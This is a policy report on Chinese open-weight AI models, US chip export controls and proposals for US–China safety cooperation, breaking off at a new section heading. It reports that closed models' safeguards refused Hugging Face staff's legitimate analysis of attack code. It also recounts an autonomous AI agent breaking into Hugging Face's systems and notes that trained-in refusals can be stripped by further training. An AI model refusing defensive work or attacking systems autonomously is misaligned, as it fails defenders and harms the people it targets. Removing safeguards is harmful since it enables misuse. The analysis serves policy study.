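# Chinese open-weight AI models, export controls and the prospects for US–China safety cooperation

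## What open-weight models are and what export controls cover

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and gives others access only through a service it can monitor or cut off. The leading American models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are closed. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and they trail the best closed models by months.

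Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. During the same period, people in both countries have called for the two governments to work together on AI safety, which means preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. China's open-weight models are relevant to both the export controls and the proposed cooperation. Some people argue that because anyone can already download these models, the two governments could cooperate on them without giving up technology. Others think the governments now fight over the models themselves. A third group thinks both views underestimate how much control of chips still matters.

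### Weights and what publication changes

A trained language model is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. A developer sets them by running enormous amounts of text through the model on specialised chips and gradually adjusting each weight so that the model better predicts what comes next. The weights stay fixed after training. Answering a question, which is called inference, means turning the user's text into numbers and doing arithmetic on them with the weights. DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) has 671 billion weights, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026) has 2.8 trillion. At one byte per weight, K3 would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so copying it costs very little. But running it takes a rack of AI chips, and serving it to millions of people takes a data centre.

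*Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI and its DigiChina project, is the fullest account of the Chinese developers. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) stress that anyone who has the weights can run the model outside the developer's own app or API, adapt it to new uses, and keep the data on their own machines. The developer of a closed model can see requests, refuse customers, add filters at short notice or withdraw the model, but the publisher of an open model has none of these controls over a copy on someone else's computer.

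In 2026, after an autonomous AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the American company that hosts most of the world's open models, its staff asked closed frontier models to analyse the captured attack code. The models' safeguards (the training and filters meant to make a model refuse or block harmful requests) prevented the analysis. The staff instead completed it with a compressed copy of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own hardware, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news site's summary of the company's mid-year report. The safeguards hindered a defender in this case, but an attacker with the same model file could have used it just as freely as Hugging Face did.

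Some safeguards are filters that run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded model does not include them. It does include the refusals that the developer trained into the weights, but the user can remove these with further training. Meinhardt and colleagues report that various investigations found the political censorship in Chinese models fairly easy to remove.

Publication is also irreversible in practice. A developer can delete its own page, but by then other people hold copies, and many have published their own versions. According to The AI Wire's summary, Alibaba's team had published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its Qwen models into a popular format for running models locally. For models released under the Apache 2.0 licence, the copyright grant is also irrevocable by its terms. If someone finds a flaw after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make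 anyone install it.

On many accounts, a model with open weights is open source in the strict sense only if its training data and code are also released. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that public availability does not necessarily imply meaningful openness. The Chinese families that Meinhardt and colleagues profile come with weights, architecture and code, under licences that have grown more permissive. Alibaba, for example, limited some sizes of Qwen 2.5 to research in 2024 but released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 in 2025. Many people use open models through DeepSeek's app or Alibaba's cloud instead of downloading them. For these users the model works like a closed one, because a Chinese company can see their data and end the service.

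### What a government can control

An export control is a legal ban or licence requirement on sending listed goods, technology or services to foreign places or persons. Some controls apply to an item wherever it goes, while others apply to particular recipients. The Entity List, for example, is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which nobody may export controlled US items without a licence. For AI, a government might restrict five things, some closer to the finished model than others.

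The October 2022 US export controls covered the most powerful chips for training language models and the equipment for manufacturing semiconductors. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, and so does serving it to a large public, so a shortage of chips can slow both. The equipment controls limit China's ability to replace imported chips with its own.

A Chinese developer can get around a ban on chip shipments by renting time in a data centre in a third country and training on chips that never enter China. The 2022 rules did not cover such rentals, and later rules cover them only in part. In January 2026, the Commerce Department opened exports of Nvidia's H200 class of chips to case-by-case review and set nine conditions. One of them, according to an article in the National Law Review, is that cloud companies receiving the chips commit not to transfer model weights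 trained on them.

A fourth target is the weights, which a government can control as it would a blueprint. A fifth is access to a model as a service, where only the model's answers leave the country. The 2022 rules covered neither, but the US government has since tried to control both. In January 2025 it added a licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models to its regulations, but it stopped enforcing the requirement that May. In June 2026 it required licences, by unpublished letter, before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two newest models.

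None of the five lets the United States control weights that a Chinese company has already published. The January 2025 rule covered models trained abroad on American chips, but only if their weights were closed. Export controls can still affect access to the chips and computing power needed to train the next model and to run current ones at scale.

### Two links between controls and safety

Arguments about whether chip controls help or hurt AI safety tend to run together two claims that need different evidence.

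One argument is that export controls improve safety by delaying Chinese developers. With fewer chips, they train less, or later, and so gain a dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in widely used software, some months after American companies do. In those months, defenders can fix the software and governments can agree on rules. This argument holds only if chips are what limits the Chinese developers and if somebody uses the delay. When the delay ends, a closed Chinese model gives the capability only to its developer and that developer's customers, while an open-weight model gives it on the day of release to everyone with the hardware to run it, including people whom no chip control was aimed at. Meinhardt and colleagues make a similar point about safety practices, observing that what happens in China "will not necessarily stay in China".

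The other claim is that export controls obstruct safety by souring talks. The argument is that Beijing reads the controls as an attempt to hold China down and sees little reason to discuss the dangers of a technology that Washington is trying to deny it. Beijing may also make progress on safety depend on concessions over chips. The way Beijing presents itself gives some support to the first part of this argument. Meinhardt and colleagues find that the Chinese government implicitly contrasts its open collaboration with US export controls, supply-chain restrictions and closed models, which it portrays as barriers to sharing AI's benefits fairly. This is evidence that Beijing resents the controls, or at least finds it useful to complain about them, but the brief does not establish whether resentment has stopped the two governments from agreeing on anything.

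"Loosening" the controls means something different under each claim. Under the delay claim, it means letting China have more or better chips, equipment or rented computing, and the harm is how many months sooner the next capable Chinese model arrives. Washington imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, and the H200 decision of January 2026 loosened the controls further. CAISI, the US government's model-testing body, put the capability lag at about eight months in May 2026. The more of that lag chips account for, the more such steps reduce safety.

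Under the talks claim, loosening means giving up a measure that Beijing resents, and Washington gains any agreement that would not have happened otherwise. It gains nothing if Beijing would have talked anyway, or if Beijing takes the chips and still refuses to talk. The measure need not be a chip control. An Entity List designation or a ban on using a model as a service may anger Beijing but barely delay Chinese training, so Washington could drop one and keep most of the delay. Both claims may be true, in which case the choice of which control to relax matters much more than whether to be "tough" or "soft".

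### The releases from DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.3

Chinese developers at first built largely on Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta. The public came to see them differently after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company spun out of a Hangzhou hedge fund, released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, under the very permissive MIT licence. The release alarmed investors, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock-market history. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April, and in June the search company Baidu, which had until then advocated closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, followed on 11 July, and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 on 28 July. By the end of that month the programmer and writer Simon Willison thought it "undeniable" that the best open-weight models came from Chinese laboratories (Willison,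 2025). OpenAI responded in August with its first open-weight language models since 2019. Chinese releases came faster in 2026, with an upgraded Kimi in January, Qwen3.5 in February, DeepSeek V4 in late April and GLM-5.2 in mid-June. CAISI's evaluators judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but promised the complete weights only for 27 July. Within a day of its release, The Wire China reports, K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for coding web interfaces, a first for a Chinese model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came in August.

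The companies behind these models have different reasons for giving them away. Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, and a developer who builds on Qwen may end up renting Alibaba's servers. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no cloud of their own and work with partners who install the models for clients. At the end of 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful models openly and thought it uncertain whether any of their strategies would be profitable. They also noted that many of the models use a "mixture of experts" design, which reduces computing by passing each piece of text through only a fraction of the weights (37 billion of R1's 671 billion). They link this design to the chip controls, though developers elsewhere, including the French company Mistral, also use it.

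### How widely the models are used

Nobody knows how many people use open-weight models, because a downloaded model does not report back. Three indirect measures fill the gap.

Hugging Face downloads are the most quoted measure of adoption. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that Chinese models had reached 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. A year earlier, the Chinese total was 97 million and the American total was 177 million. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41%. Estimates of the share vary with the models and months counted. Meinhardt and colleagues put it at 17.1% of all downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, while AI World, which counted only recently uploaded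 models, put it at over 45%.

In August 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, alongside Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Three billion in six months averages 500 million a month, more than three times the 153.6 million that Lambert and Brand recorded for Qwen in February. Growth may explain part of the difference. But the article does not describe how the downloads were counted, and the total may well include kinds of model or download sites that Lambert and Brand leave out. Their series is safer to rely on, though it stops in March.

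Download counts, even careful ones, are a poor guide to how much a model is used. Hugging Face registers a download whenever a program requests a model file, so automated software tests and bots that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate the total. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. The count also leaves out downloads from other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. For questions of safety, the worst distortion is that small models dominate the count. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads on the site and those above 100 billion for 1%, if The AI Wire's summary has Hugging Face's figures right. R1, Kimi K3 and every other model near the frontier belong to that 1%. Lambert and Brand tried to correct for this by comparing each model with others of its size, and the Chinese lead looked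 less secure. Among large general models, downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super were roughly 17 to 20 times the benchmark for their size class, while those of DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 were well below it.

Derivatives are modified versions of a published model that other people have published. Unlike a download, a derivative shows that someone has done some work with the model. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times the total for Meta, with about 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of the year. Alibaba's own figure is over 300,000, which presumably includes derivatives on other sites. Lambert and Brand's stricter count excludes format conversions and models with five or fewer downloads. By that count, 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Chinese models,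 up from 10% in November 2023. None of these figures include private modifications, which a business or a criminal would be most likely to make, and many published derivatives go unused. But derivatives do show a dependence that download counts miss. According to The AI Wire's summary, most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in 2026 build on Chinese models.

The third measure comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models from many providers and publishes how many tokens (word fragments) each one processes. This measure does capture the use of large models. In the week to 22 November 2026, the platform handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, or about 53%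 of the total. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, a French analysis of twelve months of OpenRouter data, dates the lasting Chinese lead from about 19 March 2026 and puts the Chinese share near two thirds in July. The November figure leaves out Chinese models ranked below the top nine, so it doesn't establish that the share has fallen since July.

Reported figures for Chinese models' share of OpenRouter tokens use different totals. A figure of 61% circulated after February 2026, but it covered only the ten most popular models. According to ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка*, those ten processed 8.7 trillion tokens in a week, and the Chinese models among them processed 5.3 trillion. That was about 44% of the platform's full 12.1 trillion. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* relays a consistent report from CNBC,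 with weekly shares between 30% and 46% from February on, after an average of 11% the year before. The National Law Review article puts the Chinese share of all the platform's tokens at roughly 61% in mid-2026, which fits the share near two thirds that JDN found for July.

OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, often on price, and one of the company's employees estimates that Chinese open models are 60 to 90% cheaper. The data leave out businesses that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and JDN suspects that this is why OpenAI has never ranked first there. They also leave out people who run a model on their own machines, which is the use that distinguishes open-weight models. The ranking classifies models by the developer's nationality, not by whether the weights are public. Much of the traffic goes to cheap versions. In one snapshot of the ranking, GLM 5.3 Flash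 had processed 12.3 trillion tokens, compared with 3.27 trillion for GLM 5.3.

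## The case that the spread of Chinese models makes safety cooperation easier

President Trump and President Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. A month later, Loke and Casper (2026), in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, proposed that the two governments begin with open-weight models, whose governance they call a "pragmatic starting point" for cooperation. Kristy Loke studies China's AI policy, and Stephen Casper is a computer scientist who works on safeguards. Their essay, written for The Wire China, comes closest to a full statement of the view that open models make it easier for the two countries to cooperate on safety. The argument has four premises:

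1. Both countries face misuse of models that neither can recall.
2. Anyone can test published weights, so each government can check claims about a model without sending inspectors.
3. Work on a published model hands over no controlled technology.
4. A narrow technical start needs little trust.

Loke and Casper state the premises about misuse, testing and trust. They don't state the premise about technology, which this report adds because their argument needs it. An American official who believed that joint safety work leaked technology to China would reject the work whatever its other merits.

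Other writers defend individual premises, but most of them want the two governments to discuss AI risks whether or not the models are open. Openness matters mainly to the premises about testing and technology, so the claim that Chinese open models have made cooperation easier depends mostly on those two.

### Misuse that neither government can contain

Someone in any country can use an AI model built in any country to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. In their Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) conclude from this that neither government gains from a race in which either side's model could cause a catastrophe anywhere. Loke and Casper add that open-weight model files cross borders through channels that nobody can fully monitor. For example, China blocks Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies supply a large share of what people download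 there.

Proponents also argue that, beyond avoiding harm, both governments want open models to succeed. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorses them, and Beijing has made them part of its industrial strategy. A disaster involving any open model would probably turn the public in both countries against all of them, so each government has a reason to care how safe the other country's models are.

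Chinese writers also make this case. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, considers preventing misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Xiao suggests that the two governments agree on categories of infrastructure to protect and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Xiao also cites Hugging Face's use of a Z.ai model after the 2026 break-in as a sign of how much international cooperation matters. But Hugging Face needed only the model file, not an agreement between governments, so the episode is better evidence that open models are useful to defenders than that they bring governments together.

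Two countries can share a danger without both recognising it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far the United States and China describe the same risks. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them line by line in the original languages. They tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed, using a scheme adapted from Georgetown University. They then graded the overlap on each topic. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that it agreed in part but with important differences, and "weak" that most of it showed different understandings or emphases. Two researchers graded each topic separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not calculate a formal measure of how consistent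 the coding was.

They found strong overlap on only two risks, both matters of ordinary product quality: systems that tell users too little about how they work, and systems that perform unreliably. They found moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, a category that covers help with weapons and cyberattacks. A Chinese standards committee added AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons to a draft safety standard in 2024 but removed them from a later draft. A state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it classified the subject as "content security", together with gambling and pornography. American officials were more interested in how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet, and a model that passed a test for forbidden content could still fail a test of how much it adds.

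Siddiqui and colleagues compared the methods of governance in US and Chinese documents. They found strong overlap on using AI to improve safety and on bringing companies, academics and officials together. Overlap was moderate on model evaluations, adversarial testing and outside audits, and weak on controls on inputs such as data and computing power, the category closest to chip controls. Both countries' documents stressed protecting model weights from theft, but that concern doesn't apply to a model whose developer gives the weights away.

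The study is now a historical baseline, because 161 of its 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. China has moved in the other direction. According to Knight and Singer, a Chinese governance framework of September 2025 covers AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and warns that open-source models make misuse easier to spread. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in seven areas of extreme risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. The study's "moderate" grade for dangerous capabilities therefore probably understates how much the two sides now agree on paper, although Knight and Singer add that talk about AI risk in China is still more widespread than action.

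The shared danger could also lead Washington to make a request that Beijing would refuse. After the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". That is impossible for weights already on the internet, so an official who took the aim literally would have to ask China to stop publishing new ones. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advise against using the talks to press for this. They argue that China would see the pressure as a backdoor attempt to hold back its AI industry, and that the United States places no such restriction on its own open models. The shared danger is thus a better reason to cooperate on testing and defence than on limiting what either side releases.

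### Testing without inspectors

Arms control usually requires somebody to inspect the other side's facilities. For AI, that might mean inspectors in data centres, or devices attached to chips that record how much computing a developer uses. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that inspectors might learn about a data centre's security while they check its hardware, and that a rival that helps build a verification tool might hide a backdoor in it to fake compliance.

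Anyone testing an open-weight model can download it, run it on their own hardware and repeat any experiment the other side reports. Loke and Casper conclude that checking such a model requires neither blind trust nor special infrastructure between the two countries. Both countries already test models this way. CAISI has examined DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour and compared them with American models, and a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading open coding models in China for misuse and other risks.

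Governments would most like to verify reassuring claims, such as a developer's statement that a model cannot help to make a weapon, but these are much harder to check than claims that a model can do something. If testers get a model to write working attack code, anyone with the weights can confirm the result. If they fail, they have shown only that their own methods didn't work. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of instructing a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers who did not know that trick would have underrated the model.

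Testers also can't tell from a model's weights which data went into training, how much computing it took, or whether anyone checked the model for dangerous abilities before release. Researchers have proposed ways to confirm that a model was trained on a particular dataset, but the checker needs the dataset, which developers of open-weight models often keep private. An agreement about how published models behave would be fairly easy to verify, but one about how developers train and test them would run into much the same difficulties as an agreement about closed models.

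This premise is also in some tension with the conclusion. If anyone can test a published model, neither government needs the other's help to do it, and CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission. The two governments would still have to agree on which results count as too dangerous and what a developer should do when a model produces them. Loke and Casper suggest that talks could lead to such shared standards for high-risk open-weight models, but they admit that when trust is low, each government will be tempted to use safety standards as a weapon. A government report that ranks Chinese models below American ones on safety is as useful to an American company selling a competing model as it is to a bank choosing one.

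### What safety work on a published model gives away

The premise about technology has a solid legal basis. US export regulations exempt most unclassified technology and software that has been made public without restrictions on further distribution, including by posting it on the internet. The rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use to make a gun, but none of them mentions AI models. The short-lived January 2025 control on weights exempted open models and applied to closed ones trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That threshold would have risen as better open models appeared, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

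But the exemption covers only what people have published, and safety work involves more than the model. Suppose an American tester finds a new way to make a Chinese model reveal its full ability in biology, and explains it to Chinese colleagues. Although the model is public, the exemption does not cover the unpublished method, which may work on other models too.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a January 2025 commentary, explains why such methods matter by comparing them with permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans as well. RAND thinks the same logic could justify helping to make Chinese AI safer. But many AI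 safety techniques can also make a system more capable.

RAND describes several ways this can happen. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the better-rated ones. The same procedure can make a model more helpful or make it follow Communist Party ideology. A test of how well a model carries out cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to carry them out. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers because they have fewer advanced chips.

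A safety technique can also increase risk without making the model more capable. American officials decided not to give Pakistan the nuclear locks partly because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND suggests that China might similarly put a more dependable but still flawed AI system into military use sooner.

Most of the techniques in RAND's examples are already public, at least in outline. Researchers published the basic method of training models on human feedback years ago, and Chinese developers use it. Interpretability researchers publish many of their findings. The UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, is openly available, as is a similar Singaporean system, Project Moonshot. Discussing these techniques and tools with Chinese researchers tells them little they could not already read. The parts that are not public include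 the particular prompts and procedures that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, the biological and chemical knowledge behind the hardest tests, companies' unpublished research, and what governments know about weaknesses in their own infrastructure. RAND's warning is strongest for this non-public material, and it is equally strong whether the model under discussion is open or closed.

RAND accepts that there is some truth in the objection that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but answers that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The open-weight lag is about eight months, so a few months is a large part of the American advantage. RAND's answer is weaker for techniques that improve safety a lot and capability only a little. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, gives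 the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, and thinks Americans should want even an adversary to adopt it. The principle is hard to fault, but nobody can calculate such percentages before sharing a technique. The early locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons themselves, whereas learning from human feedback is part of how developers build a model, so explaining it also reveals something about how to build one.

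To limit the risk of cooperating on testing, Knight and Singer propose that the two sides share how they test models but not what the tests contain. The two sides could discuss how to organise a red team (a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses), or how to run a laboratory study of whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds, using harmless substances in place of the real ones. They would withhold the specific tactics, the strategies for extracting sensitive data and the scientific content. Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about testing. They think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on evaluations, partly because a good test for a dangerous ability helps anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. Singer also co-wrote that paper, and the limits in his Foreign Affairs essay with Knight seem meant to address its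 concern.

Safeguards are harder to divide up in this way. Knight and Singer propose discussing content filters, usage restrictions and other tools that sit outside the model, but not approaches that require access to its inner workings, since those might reveal proprietary methods. That objection is weaker for a published model, because both sides already have the weights. But a downloaded model comes without the outside tools, so it needs safeguards in the weights that survive further training. MacCarthy and Schonander call this an unsolved technical problem and think it suitable for joint work. It probably is, but by RAND's reasoning success would hurt the United States commercially, because Chinese models with robust safeguards would appeal to customers who avoid them today.

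RAND prefers topics that involve little technology, such as risk-management frameworks, definitions of unacceptable capabilities and incident reporting. It notes that all three of China's AI regulations in force at the time required some form of incident reporting, so American officials might learn something from them. This is probably the safest agenda proposed, but it would be about as safe if every Chinese model were closed.

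### Starting with little trust

As a modest first step, Loke and Casper propose a working group of technical and policy experts from the two countries, with input from the leading developers, that would meet regularly to compare concerns and practices without needing a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a similar but fuller agenda, starting with a short list of risks that engineers can treat as technical problems: help with cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would exchange methods for finding and reducing these risks. They would not negotiate, and neither side would make its safety measures conditional on the other's.

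Under the Brookings agenda, the experts would discuss how to make open models more secure, but not whether China should publish fewer of them. The talks would exclude chip controls and Chinese access to the most advanced American models. MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly reject a trade in which Washington allows China more powerful chips and Beijing restrains its open models. They also say that American officials should not use safety talks to pursue the aim of the chip controls by other means.

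The reason for such strictness is that the previous attempt failed. At the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says the Chinese delegation mainly wanted export controls lifted. Singer and Sheehan, colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, both reject trading chips for safety. Sheehan argues that a government that adopts safety measures only as a concession will implement them badly, and that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want to discuss only chips.

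Sheehan also explains what talks can achieve without trust. American officials can't simply believe a Chinese official who says that Beijing takes a risk seriously. But over several meetings they can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards, which helps them to predict what it will do. Without any such information, each government will assume that the other is racing ahead recklessly. This is a real benefit, but it gives each government better-informed guesses about the other rather than commitments. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that the approach may not be enough.

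Knight and Singer offer a precedent for making further progress without a treaty. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, Beijing punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of heritable genes and set up a national ethics committee. Many of China's rules in this area now match those in Europe and North America, at least on paper. The precedent is encouraging, but the parallel with AI is loose. Beijing gave up little by restraining one scientist whose work had embarrassed it, whereas open models are central to its industrial plans and, as Loke and Casper acknowledge, help it reduce the effect of the chip controls.

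Not everyone in China accepts that technical talks can proceed regardless of the wider dispute, either. Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political, and asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This is a far milder request than asking for chips in return for safety, but it still makes good talks depend on when the US imposes controls, while the Brookings agenda assumes that the two can be kept apart. Talks that start narrow may need little trust between the experts, but they do need both governments to avoid disrupting them.

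### Models that nobody has published

An agreement to test published models would miss the models that may matter most, because developers use some of the most capable closed models internally before release. Outsiders would test open-weight models too late to stop their publication. Openness also helps American testers more than Chinese ones. Americans can download the best Chinese models, but the American models that Chinese testers can download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4, are not the ones that worry Beijing most. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, the model whose ability to find software flaws helped revive the talks.

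Loke and Casper respond that open models are only a starting point, and that if the working group succeeded, it could lay the groundwork for limits on dangerous capabilities in closed models as well. Xiao proposes that the two sides discuss what testing each expects before a release, which practices count as responsible, and how to report incidents. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) contains the most developed proposal. A neutral technical body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test every model, including open Chinese ones, against those standards before deployment. American cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face would host a foreign open model only after it had passed.

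These proposals would cover more models but lose the advantage of open weights, because they require much more trust than downloading a file. An auditor can test a model before release only if the developer provides access, and the other government has to believe the auditor or send its own. Testing Chinese models may soon require that trust too, since MacCarthy reports that Beijing is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. The two sides could still use today's open models to practise. They could run the same tests on the same weights, compare results, and find out whether they agree on what a dangerous result looks like before either has to let the other's auditors test an unreleased model.

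## The case that open models have become a new object of rivalry

On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models. The committees concluded that Beijing is spreading these models to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. If they are right, each company that adopts a Chinese model is a gain for China and a loss for the United States. Loke and Casper want the US and Chinese governments to test the models together, but on the committees' view, joint work to make the models safer would also help China sell them.

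In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) explains how such a gain could build on itself. Wide use of a model leads to faster improvement, which attracts more users. On this account, popularity today helps decide whose models are best later, even if the free downloads earn nothing now.

### The House inquiry

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, both under Republican chairmen, sent their first letters in April 2026 to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They wrote to the delivery company DoorDash in July. The Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the press release that accompanied the report, lists the committees' questions: where the models come from, how their developers trained them, how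 companies acquire them, and whether American companies have a cheap domestic alternative.

Over seven months, the three companies gave the committees documents, written answers, briefings and records of their own model evaluations. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and held closed-door meetings with officials, industry and academics. All three companies had publicly acknowledged using Chinese models, so their answers are good evidence of why companies choose these models but not of how many do. Readers also can't check what the committees heard in private or read the report's classified annex.

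The report makes five findings:

1. Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies adopt them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress comes from distillation (training on the outputs of American models), and American firms help to supply the training data.
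4. Beijing supports open release as a deliberate way to expand global dependence, and the developers have begun to charge for what they first gave away.
5. The risks grow as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

These findings mix three claims about harm. Commercial dependence would be a problem for the United States even if every Chinese model were safe. Hidden behaviour or political bias would harm the companies that use a model, and their customers. Help to attackers would harm people who have never used a Chinese model. The committees mixed these claims in their letters of April 2026. IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks* reports that they warned of covert censorship, of customer data reaching companies under Chinese law, and of terrorists using models without safeguards. Each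 claim needs its own evidence, and a measure that addresses one may do nothing about another.

### The comparison with Huawei and DJI

In 2012, the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. Cheap drones from another Chinese company, DJI, spread in a similar way among police departments, farmers and the operators of power grids and pipelines. The federal government did not move to restrict new foreign-made drones until December 2025. The committees expect AI models to follow the same course, with users adopting them because they are cheap and useful, then coming to rely on them until they are expensive to remove.

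They also think models will be harder to find than Huawei radios. A radio stands on a particular tower, and the carrier has a record of buying it. But suppose a software company downloads a Qwen model, trains it further on customer-service conversations and renames it. A second company builds the renamed model into a help-desk product, which a bank then buys. Permissive licences allow this, and the bank may never learn that Alibaba trained the original. Something similar happened with Cursor. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Cursor's parent, Anysphere, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi.

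The problem extends beyond Chinese models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the global supply chain for AI software as incredibly difficult to audit and attributes this to the technology rather than to China (CNAS, 2026). One of the committees' twelve recommendations is an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. It would also help a buyer trace a faulty American model.

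The comparison with Huawei is weaker here because AI models are usually easier to replace. A crew has to climb a tower to replace a radio, whereas a company can often just send its requests to a different model and check that the answers are still good enough. The committees say that replacing adapted models can take months of work, but replacing Huawei's equipment took years. Switching would be harder for Anysphere than for most companies because it would have to repeat its own training on a new base model. Even so, Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the company told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops its own Grok models, so Anysphere has an alternative that most companies lack.

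### Commercial dependence

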